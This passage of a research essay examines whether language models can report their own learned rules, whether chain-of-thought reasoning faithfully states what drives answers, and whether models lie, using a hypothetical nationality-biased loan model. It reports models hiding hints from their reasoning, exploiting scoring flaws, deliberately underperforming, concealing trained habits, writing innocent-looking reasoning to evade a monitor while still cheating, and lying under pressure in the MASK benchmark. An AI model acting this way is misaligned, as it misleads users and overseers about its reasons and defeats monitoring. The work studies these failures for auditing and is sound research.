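Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave language models a task like Reber's. The models saw strings of five words, labelled true or false according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, until it classified more than 90% of new strings correctly for each of ten kinds of rule, even when they altered the strings to cause errors. They then asked it to state the rule in its own words, and none of its 200 answers were correct.

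Their marking satisfied the information criterion because they accepted any statement that fitted the model's behaviour, even if it wasn't the rule they had in mind. GPT-3 did a little better on a more sensitive question, which asked it to choose between two statements. It beat chance on about half of the ten kinds of rule. After training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten when it had to state the rule in its own words.

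GPT-4 did far better without any such training. On the three kinds of rule it classified best, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and always chose the right statement when given two. These models are long out of date, and the jump between them shows that one model's failure is a poor guide to what the next can do.

The task also doesn't require self-knowledge. The labelled examples were in the prompt when the model had to state the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them, as anyone else could. The same is true of a later test in *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025), which showed two OpenAI models an invented language where some nouns took the plural ending "-ka" and others were irregular. With five regular nouns and four exceptions, o3-mini put "-ka" on new nouns 76% of the time and afterwards identified it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. GPT-4o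 used "-ka" 42% of the time and never identified it as the regular ending.

In a second invented language, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, correct or not. In many runs it reported that it had found no general rule and was comparing sentences with the ones it had memorised. That report fits its behaviour well, but a test that accepted only the rules of the grammar would have marked the report as a failure.

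Asking for the rule during the task may also disturb what the experimenter wants to measure. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that both people and models get worse at artificial-grammar tasks when they have to put their reasoning into words. This effect may partly explain GPT-4o's trouble with the swapping rule.

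### Models that describe their own training

The loan model's case is different because it learned its rule in training, and its prompt contains no labelled examples from which to work the rule out. Jan Betley and colleagues studied such cases in 2025, including models trained on choices in which the riskier option was always chosen, without any description of the pattern. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could then say that they were risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another of Betley's examples, in which a model trained on insecure computer code could state "The code I write is insecure".

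Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report finer details. They invented 100 shoppers, such as one named Macbeth who buys flats, and gave each five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height. Each shopper multiplied every feature by its weight and chose the option with the higher total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices per shopper, without showing them the weights.

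They then estimated the weights each model actually used from thousands of new choices, and separately asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Before the training, the models' reports had almost no relation to these weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the match. The models reported their weights in conversations that didn't include their choices, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from those choices.

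Training on correct reports for half of the shoppers raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. People given similar tasks have reached about 0.80 at best.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated Betley's experiments on open models and looked inside them. They used the smallest possible version of LoRA, the method that trained the loan model. If a layer of the network normally turns its input x into Wx, the correction makes it produce

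Wx + (a · x)b,

where a and b are two learned lists of numbers. It can only push the layer's output along the single direction b, by an amount that depends on the input. Yet that was enough for a model to describe itself as risk-seeking every time, and for another to describe its code as insecure 85% of the time. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity worked about as well.

The patterns were specific to their subjects. The pattern for risk produced the right description of insecure code only about 20% of the time, and the one for insecure code did worse on risk. This is evidence against the idea that any such training switches on a general ability to self-describe. It doesn't show that models lack a general ability, because a pattern learned from gambles contains no information about code.

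The fixed pattern may instead just make all risk-related outputs more likely, including choosing the gamble and answering a question with the word "risk". The self-description would then be true, but the model could produce it without representing anything about its own tendencies.

### An added module for confessing

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to make models describe tendencies that they don't otherwise report. They made hundreds of copies of one model and trained a different known behaviour into each. They then trained a single small LoRA module that made any copy it was added to describe its own behaviour. Finally, they added the module to models with behaviours that it had not been trained on.

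One test used 56 models that other researchers had given concerning habits and then trained not to confess them. An automated investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the module, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. With the module, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their habit at least some of the time.

The module did not always produce complete or accurate confessions. One model had learned dozens of habits, all of which exploited flaws in the program that scored its answers. It admitted 16 of 52 with the module and 2 without it, but never said what the habits were for. Models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher admitted answering harmful requests but didn't mention the cipher. When the researchers looked for models that deliberately underperform, the module produced that confession in 33% of answers from models that did so and 15.8%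 of answers from models that didn't.

It is also unclear whether the report comes from the original model or from the module. The module adds weights that the original model didn't have, so its success shows only that training left information these weights can turn into words. The original model may use that information only to carry out its habit. For the 56 models trained not to confess, the module may instead be removing an obstacle, as calming down removes Kate's panic in the exam. That explanation is less likely for the loan model, which wasn't trained to conceal its habit.

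Another tool translates a model's internal activity into English. Its developers check a translation by seeing whether a second program can rebuild the activity from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a translation can be good enough to identify a state but still be wrong about what the state does.

### Self-descriptions that fit any model

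In all these successes, researchers had either trained the habit into the model or trained the model to explain that kind of choice. Models seem to know much less about their ordinary behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve language models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04.

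The models' self-reports predicted their behaviour better, at 0.24, when the researchers showed them the exact test questions. But their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and other models' self-reports predicted it better, at 0.35. The largest recent models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

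Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were applying a general theory of how AI assistants behave, a conclusion very close to Nisbett and Wilson's about people. Here too, outsiders do as well as the model being asked. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

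This seems to conflict with earlier work by Felix Binder and colleagues, who found that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. But Binder's models predicted features of a single response, which a model might do by working out the response internally and reading off the feature. A single response doesn't show how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised but improved little at other kinds, and the training changed the behaviour they were predicting.

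### Where a correct report comes from

A correct self-report can have at least three sources. A model may be reading one of its own inner states, inferring the answer from text it has already written, or repeating something from its training data that happens to be true of it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that only the first source can meet. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different inner state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, without passing through the model's own written output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins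 "I am thinking about" and ends with "love", without having recognised anything about itself. A model whose training makes the word "risk" more likely could appear risk-aware in the same way.

To test for introspection, Lindsey recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model, then added that activity while the model was doing something else. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic models from 2025, noticed and named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They reported it before it had affected their writing, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the fourth condition, and reports that the models usually failed.

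Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less strict definition than Lindsey's. They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it, by any route. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do, so they attributed the description to imitation of human writers. They also asked it to estimate its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. When the setting was low, Gemini correctly estimated that it was low because its recent answers had been consistent and focused. They consider this a minimal case of introspection, but Lindsey's third condition excludes it.

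The lighter definition fits the way people sometimes learn what they think by listening to themselves. But it makes introspection less useful as evidence, because an auditor can also read a model's output. The stricter conditions matter more for the loan model, because the auditor needs information that the decisions don't already show.

Plunkett and colleagues' results make repetition and inference from written output unlikely, but they don't establish that the models were reading an inner state. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices might also have made the models tend to state the right weights without looking inward. Training would then have caused both the report and the behaviour, and neither would depend on the other.

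### Asking the loan model

An experimenter could open a new conversation with the loan model, show it no applications, and ask what it bases its recommendations on. It would probably mention income, expenses and job stability, since loan officers are supposed to consider these and the model already cites them in its stated reasoning. The original Qwen would presumably give the same answer, so the experimenter would learn very little from the loan model's answer.

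She would learn much more from a correct answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with access to its own rule would admit to favouring Canadians 20% of the time, and a model without access would do so 1% of the time. An admission would be 20 times as likely from a model with access as from one without, while silence or denial would be only about 1.2 times as likely from a model without access as from one with it. Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen models of up to 14 billion weights described their trained habits less than 10% of the time without the added module, so the loan model's silence would be unsurprising even if it could sometimes report its rule.

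After the open question, she should offer a choice, such as whether the model approves Canadians or Americans more often. This test is more sensitive, but the model may simply guess. She can check for this by asking the version trained on reversed labels, which should give the opposite answer.

She should ask separately which applicants the bank approves, since a model could answer that correctly and still say that it judges people only on their finances.

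If the model did report favouring Canadians, she could test whether the report depends on the preference by switching off parts of the LoRA corrections until the preference disappeared, then asking again. If the model no longer reported the preference but could still answer other questions about itself, the report would probably depend on whatever produces the preference. If it still reported favouring Canadians while treating them and Americans alike, training would have given it an accurate description of its original preference that was separate from whatever produced the preference.

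## What an omission from stated reasoning shows

A model writes its stated reasoning with every answer, so an auditor can read it without questioning the model. The loan model never gives nationality as a reason, but that alone doesn't show that it is unaware of its own rule. People may leave a reason out to keep an explanation short, or because they don't know the reason, are wrong about how they decided, or prefer not to say.

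### What faithful reasoning requires

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call stated reasoning faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. A faithful account can simplify the network's calculations rather than list them all, as long as it gets the causes right.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Reasoning is plausible if it convinces a reader, as each of the loan model's analyses might. It has causal influence if the answer depends on it, and the test that swapped the applicant's nationality showed that the loan model's answers do depend on its analyses. Reasoning is complete if it leaves out no important factor. A woman who says she took the bus because it was raining may be telling the truth, but her explanation is incomplete if her bicycle's flat tyre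 was also a reason.

Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, while some of their critics treat it as separate. That disagreement is only about the meaning of "faithfulness". Their more substantial disagreement is over whether a missing factor is a sign that the reasons the model does give are wrong.

Jia and colleagues instead count reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. The loan model's reasoning is fairly faithful by that definition, but nobody could learn from it why the model rejected the American with the $1,090 deficit. A definition based on the content of the reasoning is more useful for questions about omissions.

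### The hint test

Researchers usually look for omissions by planting a factor themselves, so that they know what the reasoning should mention. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
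4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. That result is the most like the loan experiment, where training also rewarded the final answer and the model learned to use a factor without citing it.

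Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and others that somebody had obtained the answer key without permission. Hints written in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted them.

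A different method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6%. It started with a keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested", then used a panel of three language models to judge only the remaining cases. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, attributes the gap mainly to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A model might write that a professor favours C, say it will work the problem out independently, and then build a case for C. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the hint served as a reason may not.

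The gap was widest for the professor hint, where the keyword method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these cases, barely more than the 54% expected by chance. The ranking of models also depended on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

The loan experiment shows why the stricter question is better. With a keyword search, every recap that named the applicant's nationality would have counted as an acknowledgement.

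The wording of the hint also matters. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's group had found, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. A switch in step 3 also doesn't always show that the hint was responsible. If a model has no strong preference between options, adding almost any sentence might change its answer, and the new answer would sometimes match the hint by chance. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate.

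### Whether silence is only incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to claims like those of Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a network does many things at once, so any description of this in a few sentences has to leave something out. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without being wrong.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the relevant reasoning unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on the reasoning that had failed. The first replaces all of the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. For one model and one kind of hint, 60% of the reasoning passed, though the share was much lower in many other conditions. The second trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checks whether its immediate answer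 changes. At least half of the reasoning from one of the models passed this second test.

The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint missed about two-thirds of those that human readers found, so some of the reasoning classed as silent may have mentioned the hint. They repeated both tests using only reasoning that contained no hint-related words, and their findings held.

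But both tests measure causal influence, so they can disagree with the hint test without showing that it is mistaken. They can also disagree with other tests of causal influence. Replacing an analysis with dots tests whether the model needs the text. The loan model mostly followed its rule even when it had to answer without reasoning, so the dots would usually leave its recommendation unchanged, and the analysis would fail the test. But the swap test, which measures whether the model uses the text, showed that the recommendation usually follows the analysis when there is one.

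Zaman and Srivastava also carried out something like the swap test on reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They let p stand for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, averaged over questions, and separated two effects:

direct effect = p(hinted question, old reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, new reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

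The model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. Suppose p is 10% for the plain question with the old reasoning. If adding only the hint raises p to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If substituting only the new reasoning raises p from 10% to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was a line of computer markup that gave the answer outright, while the indirect effect was larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the favoured options. A bigger model, Qwen-3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with the markup hint, meaning its reasoning made it less likely to choose the hinted answer.

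These results are good evidence that reasoning that omits the rule can affect the decision and isn't always added afterward. They don't show that the reasoning is accurate. Inaccurate reasoning can also cause a decision, as when the loan model's pessimistic analyses cause it to reject Americans.

### Drawing more than one response

Zaman and Srivastava offer another argument for incompleteness. If a model leaves out a hint only to save space, they reason, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts at the same question. They therefore collect n responses in which the model gave the hinted answer, and count the number c that acknowledge the hint. The chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one acknowledgement is

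faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 responses in 10 acknowledge the hint, one draw succeeds 20% of the time. Four draws succeed 67% of the time, because 70 of the 210 possible sets of four contain only silent responses, and 1 − 70/210 is two-thirds.

However, the score rises with k whenever c is above zero. In this example it reaches 100% at the ninth draw, because only eight responses leave out the rule. A witness who admitted being at the scene in two of ten interviews would get the same scores, and we wouldn't infer from them that he left it out of the other eight to save time.

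Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out favourable responses. They argue that if models were faithful only at random, the score should rise with more draws in a similar way for every hint. Instead, it rose steeply for some hints and hardly at all for others. With the professor hint, one small model scored close to 90% at sixteen draws, while the small models' scores stayed almost flat with the markup and black squares hints.

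That doesn't follow, because a model could mention hints at random, some more often than others. If it acknowledged the professor in 13% of its responses, independently each time, it would have about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in sixteen draws. If it acknowledged the markup in 0.5% of them, the chance would be about 8%. The curves show how often a model acknowledges each hint, but not why it leaves the hint out the rest of the time.

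Repeated sampling is still useful for finding out whether a model can ever cite a factor. The loan model never cited nationality in 2,000 test responses, so c would probably be zero for almost any application, and the score would be zero for every k.

### Answers that researchers can read early

Other studies look for omissions by examining the model's internal activity. If an experimenter can read the final answer from that activity while the question is still presented as open in the text, the text omits how far the model has already settled on an answer.

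*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to predict two large models' final answers from unfinished reasoning: training probes on the models' internal activity, cutting the reasoning short and making the models answer at once, and having another language model read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader matched their accuracy only later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had given the model's final answer a probability of over 90% before the model wrote any of this.

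On harder science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. Boppana and colleagues found that the difference between the rates at which the two gained accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.012 on these questions, compared with 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions. They also found that remarks such as "wait, let me reconsider" were about twice as common per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout, so these remarks seem to reflect real uncertainty.

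Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models, including Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that the loan researchers trained. They placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning began and scored it by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5. For this Qwen model, the probe scored 1.00 on spotting anachronisms and 0.96 on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. It scored only 0.78 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy more.

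Pushing the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer often changed their conclusions. The reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported the new answer. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi, but after the change it accepted the sentence and wrote that Messi is a basketball player.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when models had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision very well before the first token of reasoning, and pushing the models' internal activity toward the opposite decision reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest settings. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under the intervention it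 argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes can also predict hint use. Probes applied before any reasoning did about as well as a monitor, a language model that read all of the reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) prints the monitor's instructions, which were to judge whether the model would probably have answered differently without the hint. This is a better question than whether the hint appears in the text.

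None of this shows that a model has always settled on an answer before it writes. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the word "Canadian" can predict the loan model's recommendation before the analysis begins, without finding a decision inside the model. A probe may likewise detect only a feature of the question that will influence the answer later. The interventions don't remove this doubt, because both teams kept altering the models' activity during the writing, which may have changed the reasoning as it went along instead of reversing an earlier decision.

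*Why2Speak* (2026) provides a counterexample in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still scored only 0.64 to 0.68, hardly better than the 0.63 of a program that saw only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's score jumped to 0.976, but a probe applied at that point may only be detecting what the model has already written.

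Written reasoning can also override a model's early leaning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on the anachronism questions with reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though the probe could predict the original answer almost perfectly in advance. GPT-4o's trouble with the swapping rule fits this pattern, since its written argument can override a good immediate guess.

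### Easy and hard tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how much a model's written reasoning steps affect its answers on tasks of different difficulty. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't controlled the outcome.

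Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. The kind of error doesn't explain the trend, because when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the model still went wrong in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and 64.5% on long calculations. Errors placed early in the reasoning did more damage than late ones.

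A small DeepSeek model specially trained in reasoning followed far fewer errors, at most 16.8% on any of the three sets, and this share didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Jia and Mu suggest that the training encourages a model to check its work. They didn't test very large models, and they measured difficulty by each model's own accuracy, so a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

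The experiment measures whether the text controls the answer, not whether it describes what happened inside the model. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation that justifies her answer, but an error in it wouldn't change that answer. The loan model's analyses do influence its recommendation, but they misrepresent what the recommendation depends on.

The model did not ignore its own analysis, even though the loan rule is very easy. Jia and Mu probably got a different result because they changed less. They corrupted one step, which a model can pass over when it knows the answer. The swap test left a whole argument for the other verdict in place, as Cox and colleagues did with the anachronisms, and a whole argument seems to influence the model even when it could have answered correctly without one.

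What we can infer from an omission therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If the model can't solve a problem without working it out in writing, most of the work has to appear on the page, so a missing step is a reason to suspect a shortcut. On an easy problem, the model may have done the work before writing anything, so a missing step is less informative. But a hint can affect the answer to a hard problem too, by making the model choose steps that lead to the hinted answer.

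### Four kinds of omission

The table separates four reasons why stated reasoning might leave out a factor that affected the answer.

| Why the factor is missing | Evidence that would support this | What follows about knowledge and belief |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: the model could state the factor but keeps its account short | It cites the factor when it has more room or a request for detail | The silence is no evidence against either |
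| No access: the factor affects the answer, but the model can't put it into words | Repeated attempts and sensitive questions never bring it out, while the behaviour continues | It counts against belief on views that require conscious access or free use in reasoning, but leaves room for tacit knowledge, skill or habit |
| Mistaken self-description: the model gives a wrong account of how it reached the answer | Interventions contradict the account, and the model gives it even when it has nothing to hide | The model doesn't know how it decided, though it may still know the rule |
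| Concealment: the model could state the factor but withholds it from a particular reader | It cites the factor in one setting and drops it where citing it would have a cost | The model has the information in a form it can use and express, which favours belief, and knowledge if the information is true |

No reasoner can state every rule of inference it uses, so some compression is unavoidable. Barez and colleagues call reasoning that leaves out a shortcut in this way "lossy, not false". But saving space is a poor explanation for many omissions in hint tests, because Chen's group found that reasoning which left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning which acknowledged it. The loan model also had room to recap the applicant's details, often including nationality, and discuss the deficit at length.

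Lack of access is harder to establish, because a better question might still get the model to state the rule. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) studied models that write a long reasoning text and then a separate answer for the user. In 11.8% of the cases where a model followed a hint, neither text contained a hint-related keyword. Some models may have referred to the hint in other words, so this figure doesn't measure how often they lacked access.

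*Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way a lack of access could arise. A hint might slightly bias many sentences in turn, without the model relying on it at any one point. An experimenter can look for this build-up by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and seeing how the answers shift. The loan model's results look like such a build-up, since nationality kept influencing its analysis throughout.

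A clear case of a model misdescribing its own method comes from simple arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines several processes, one of which resembles looking up the rough sum of two numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had no obvious reason to hide the other method. The model could add, so its mistake about the method is not evidence that it didn't know the sum.

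A case with a trigonometry problem is harder to classify. The prompt suggested that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4. Barez and colleagues report that its internal activity showed it working backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, which it presented as the result of a calculation. Whether this was concealment or a mistake about its own procedure, the model combined the hint with arithmetic to work out the earlier step, and Stich treats that sort of combination as a mark of belief.

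The most suggestive evidence of concealment is a difference between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it tells the user. In 55.4% of Young's cases, hint-related keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B used such keywords in 93% of its reasoning but in none of the 819 answers that followed. These models could put the hint into words, so a simple lack of access can't explain why their answers left it out.

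A model that mentions a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer isn't necessarily hiding it, because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. Models dropped references to a stolen answer key more often than references to a professor (62.7% against 38.7%), as one would expect if they avoided embarrassing admissions. But the highest figure was 72.2%, for the hint about an earlier answer. One of the keywords for that hint was "consistent", which is common in ordinary reasoning, so some of the matches may not have been references to the hint. Young suggests that the pattern comes from training that rewards only the answer, not from an intention to deceive.

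An omission is stronger evidence of concealment if it depends on what the model stands to lose. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised models in training when a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating. But training might have removed the sentences that revealed cheating without the model understanding why they were missing. An experimenter could check by telling the model that nobody will read or score its reasoning. If the model then started admitting to cheating again, it would have kept the ability to do so while leaving the admissions out.

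*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a design that could also help distinguish concealment from poor self-reporting. It inserts into a model's reasoning a made-up reason for leaving something out, then tests whether the model discloses that reason. One such reason was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and another was to avoid him out of hatred for humans. A model that admitted the mild reason but not the hateful one would seem to be concealing something, while one that admitted neither might just be poor at reporting what had influenced it.

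Lack of access is the most likely of the four explanations for why the loan model left out nationality. Compression is probably not the reason, since the model had plenty of room and left nationality out consistently. Concealment fits poorly because the model also mostly left out harmless factors such as education. It may have given a mistaken account of what its recommendations depend on as well, since a model that can't report the real cause still has to write something when instructed to give an analysis.

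## Honesty when the stated reason is not the one that decides

The American with the $1,090 deficit got a false account of why the loan model turned him down. Whether that account was a lie, a mistake or neither depends partly on what the model believed. It may seem unfair to call the model's analyses dishonest if it can't put its rule into words.

### Lying, misleading and getting it wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition of lying, in which a liar says something she believes to be false and intends her listener to accept it as true. An actor playing a murderer says many things he believes to be false, but he isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to accept them as true.

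People can also mislead without saying anything false. A man who bought a car yesterday might tell a buyer today that it has never broken down while he has owned it. That is true, but he says it because he expects the buyer to conclude that the car is reliable.

A sincere error is a false statement that the speaker believes. Failing to disclose means leaving out something the listener had a right to hear.

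Lying, misleading and sincere error all depend on what the speaker believes. A liar believes that her statement is false, someone who misleads believes that the listener will draw the wrong conclusion, and someone who is sincerely mistaken believes the false statement. But an institution can fail to disclose something regardless of what anyone in it believes. A bank that must give its reasons for refusing a loan fails in that duty if it gives the wrong ones, even if all its staff thought they were right.

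### One analysis, three interpretations

*Do models say what they learn?* instructed the model to explain its "thought process", so a reader will take each analysis as an account of how the model reached its verdict. Most of what the model wrote about the American is true or a matter of opinion. He was 65, and his expenses did exceed his income. But the analysis also implies that these facts decided his case, which is false.

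If the model believes it decides by nationality and wants the reader to think otherwise, the analysis is deceptive. Most of it misleads without lying, as the car's owner does, but the remark that the applicant may struggle to repay would be a lie if the model didn't believe it. The relevant belief is about the model's own decisions, not about the labels.

The model might instead have beliefs about deficits and retirement but only a habit of favouring Canadians. It could then sincerely take the deficit to be its reason, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study sincerely denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. Or the analysis might not express any view about the model's reasons. The model has learned to write a page of financial commentary before each verdict, and it may not mean the page as an explanation.

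If the model has no beliefs, it can't be sincere or insincere. Its analysis is simply inaccurate, like the reading on a broken fuel gauge.

The analysis misinforms the applicant in all of these cases. He might spend a year cutting his expenses, apply again with a surplus and get the same answer. He also sees no reason to complain of discrimination, because nothing he has read mentions it. The analyses also misinform any of the bank's managers who check them one at a time.

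If the model has no beliefs, it hasn't wronged the applicant by deceiving him, but the people who let it judge his application may have wronged him by not checking the model. The loan researchers point out that anyone who tracked the share of Americans approved in each batch could detect the rule fairly easily, if they thought to look at nationality.

### Testing whether a model says what it believes

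Honesty is different from accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it is mistaken is still honest, and a bigger model that gets the date right is more accurate but not more honest. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and withheld the other 500 to check whether developers were tuning their models to the published ones.

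Each example concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then has three steps:

1. Give the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking for publicity material that would benefit from it.
2. Ask about the same claim neutrally, three times, without the pressure. For yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions to check that the answers fit together.
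3. Have another language model work out which answer each response commits to, then compare the pressured statement with the neutral answers.

Ren and colleagues count a lie when a model's answer under pressure conflicts with the belief shown by its neutral answers. They don't count one if the model evades the question under pressure or if its neutral answers are inconsistent, because they hold that a model can't lie about something it has no belief about. When they checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time.

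In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest, which supports their view that the test detects more than confusion.

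Some later models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of figures from Anthropic, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta.

Scores from different reports aren't strictly comparable, partly because there are two ways to calculate them. Suppose a model lies in 30 of 100 examples and has no consistent belief in another 20. If all the examples count, it avoids lying 70% of the time. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* prefers a normalised score, which leaves out the examples where the testers couldn't identify a belief. The model then scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

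Other researchers have changed the comparison. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes checking the pressured statement against the model's belief "or the ground truth". Checking against the truth brings back the confusion Ren and colleagues set out to avoid, since a model can say something false that it believes.

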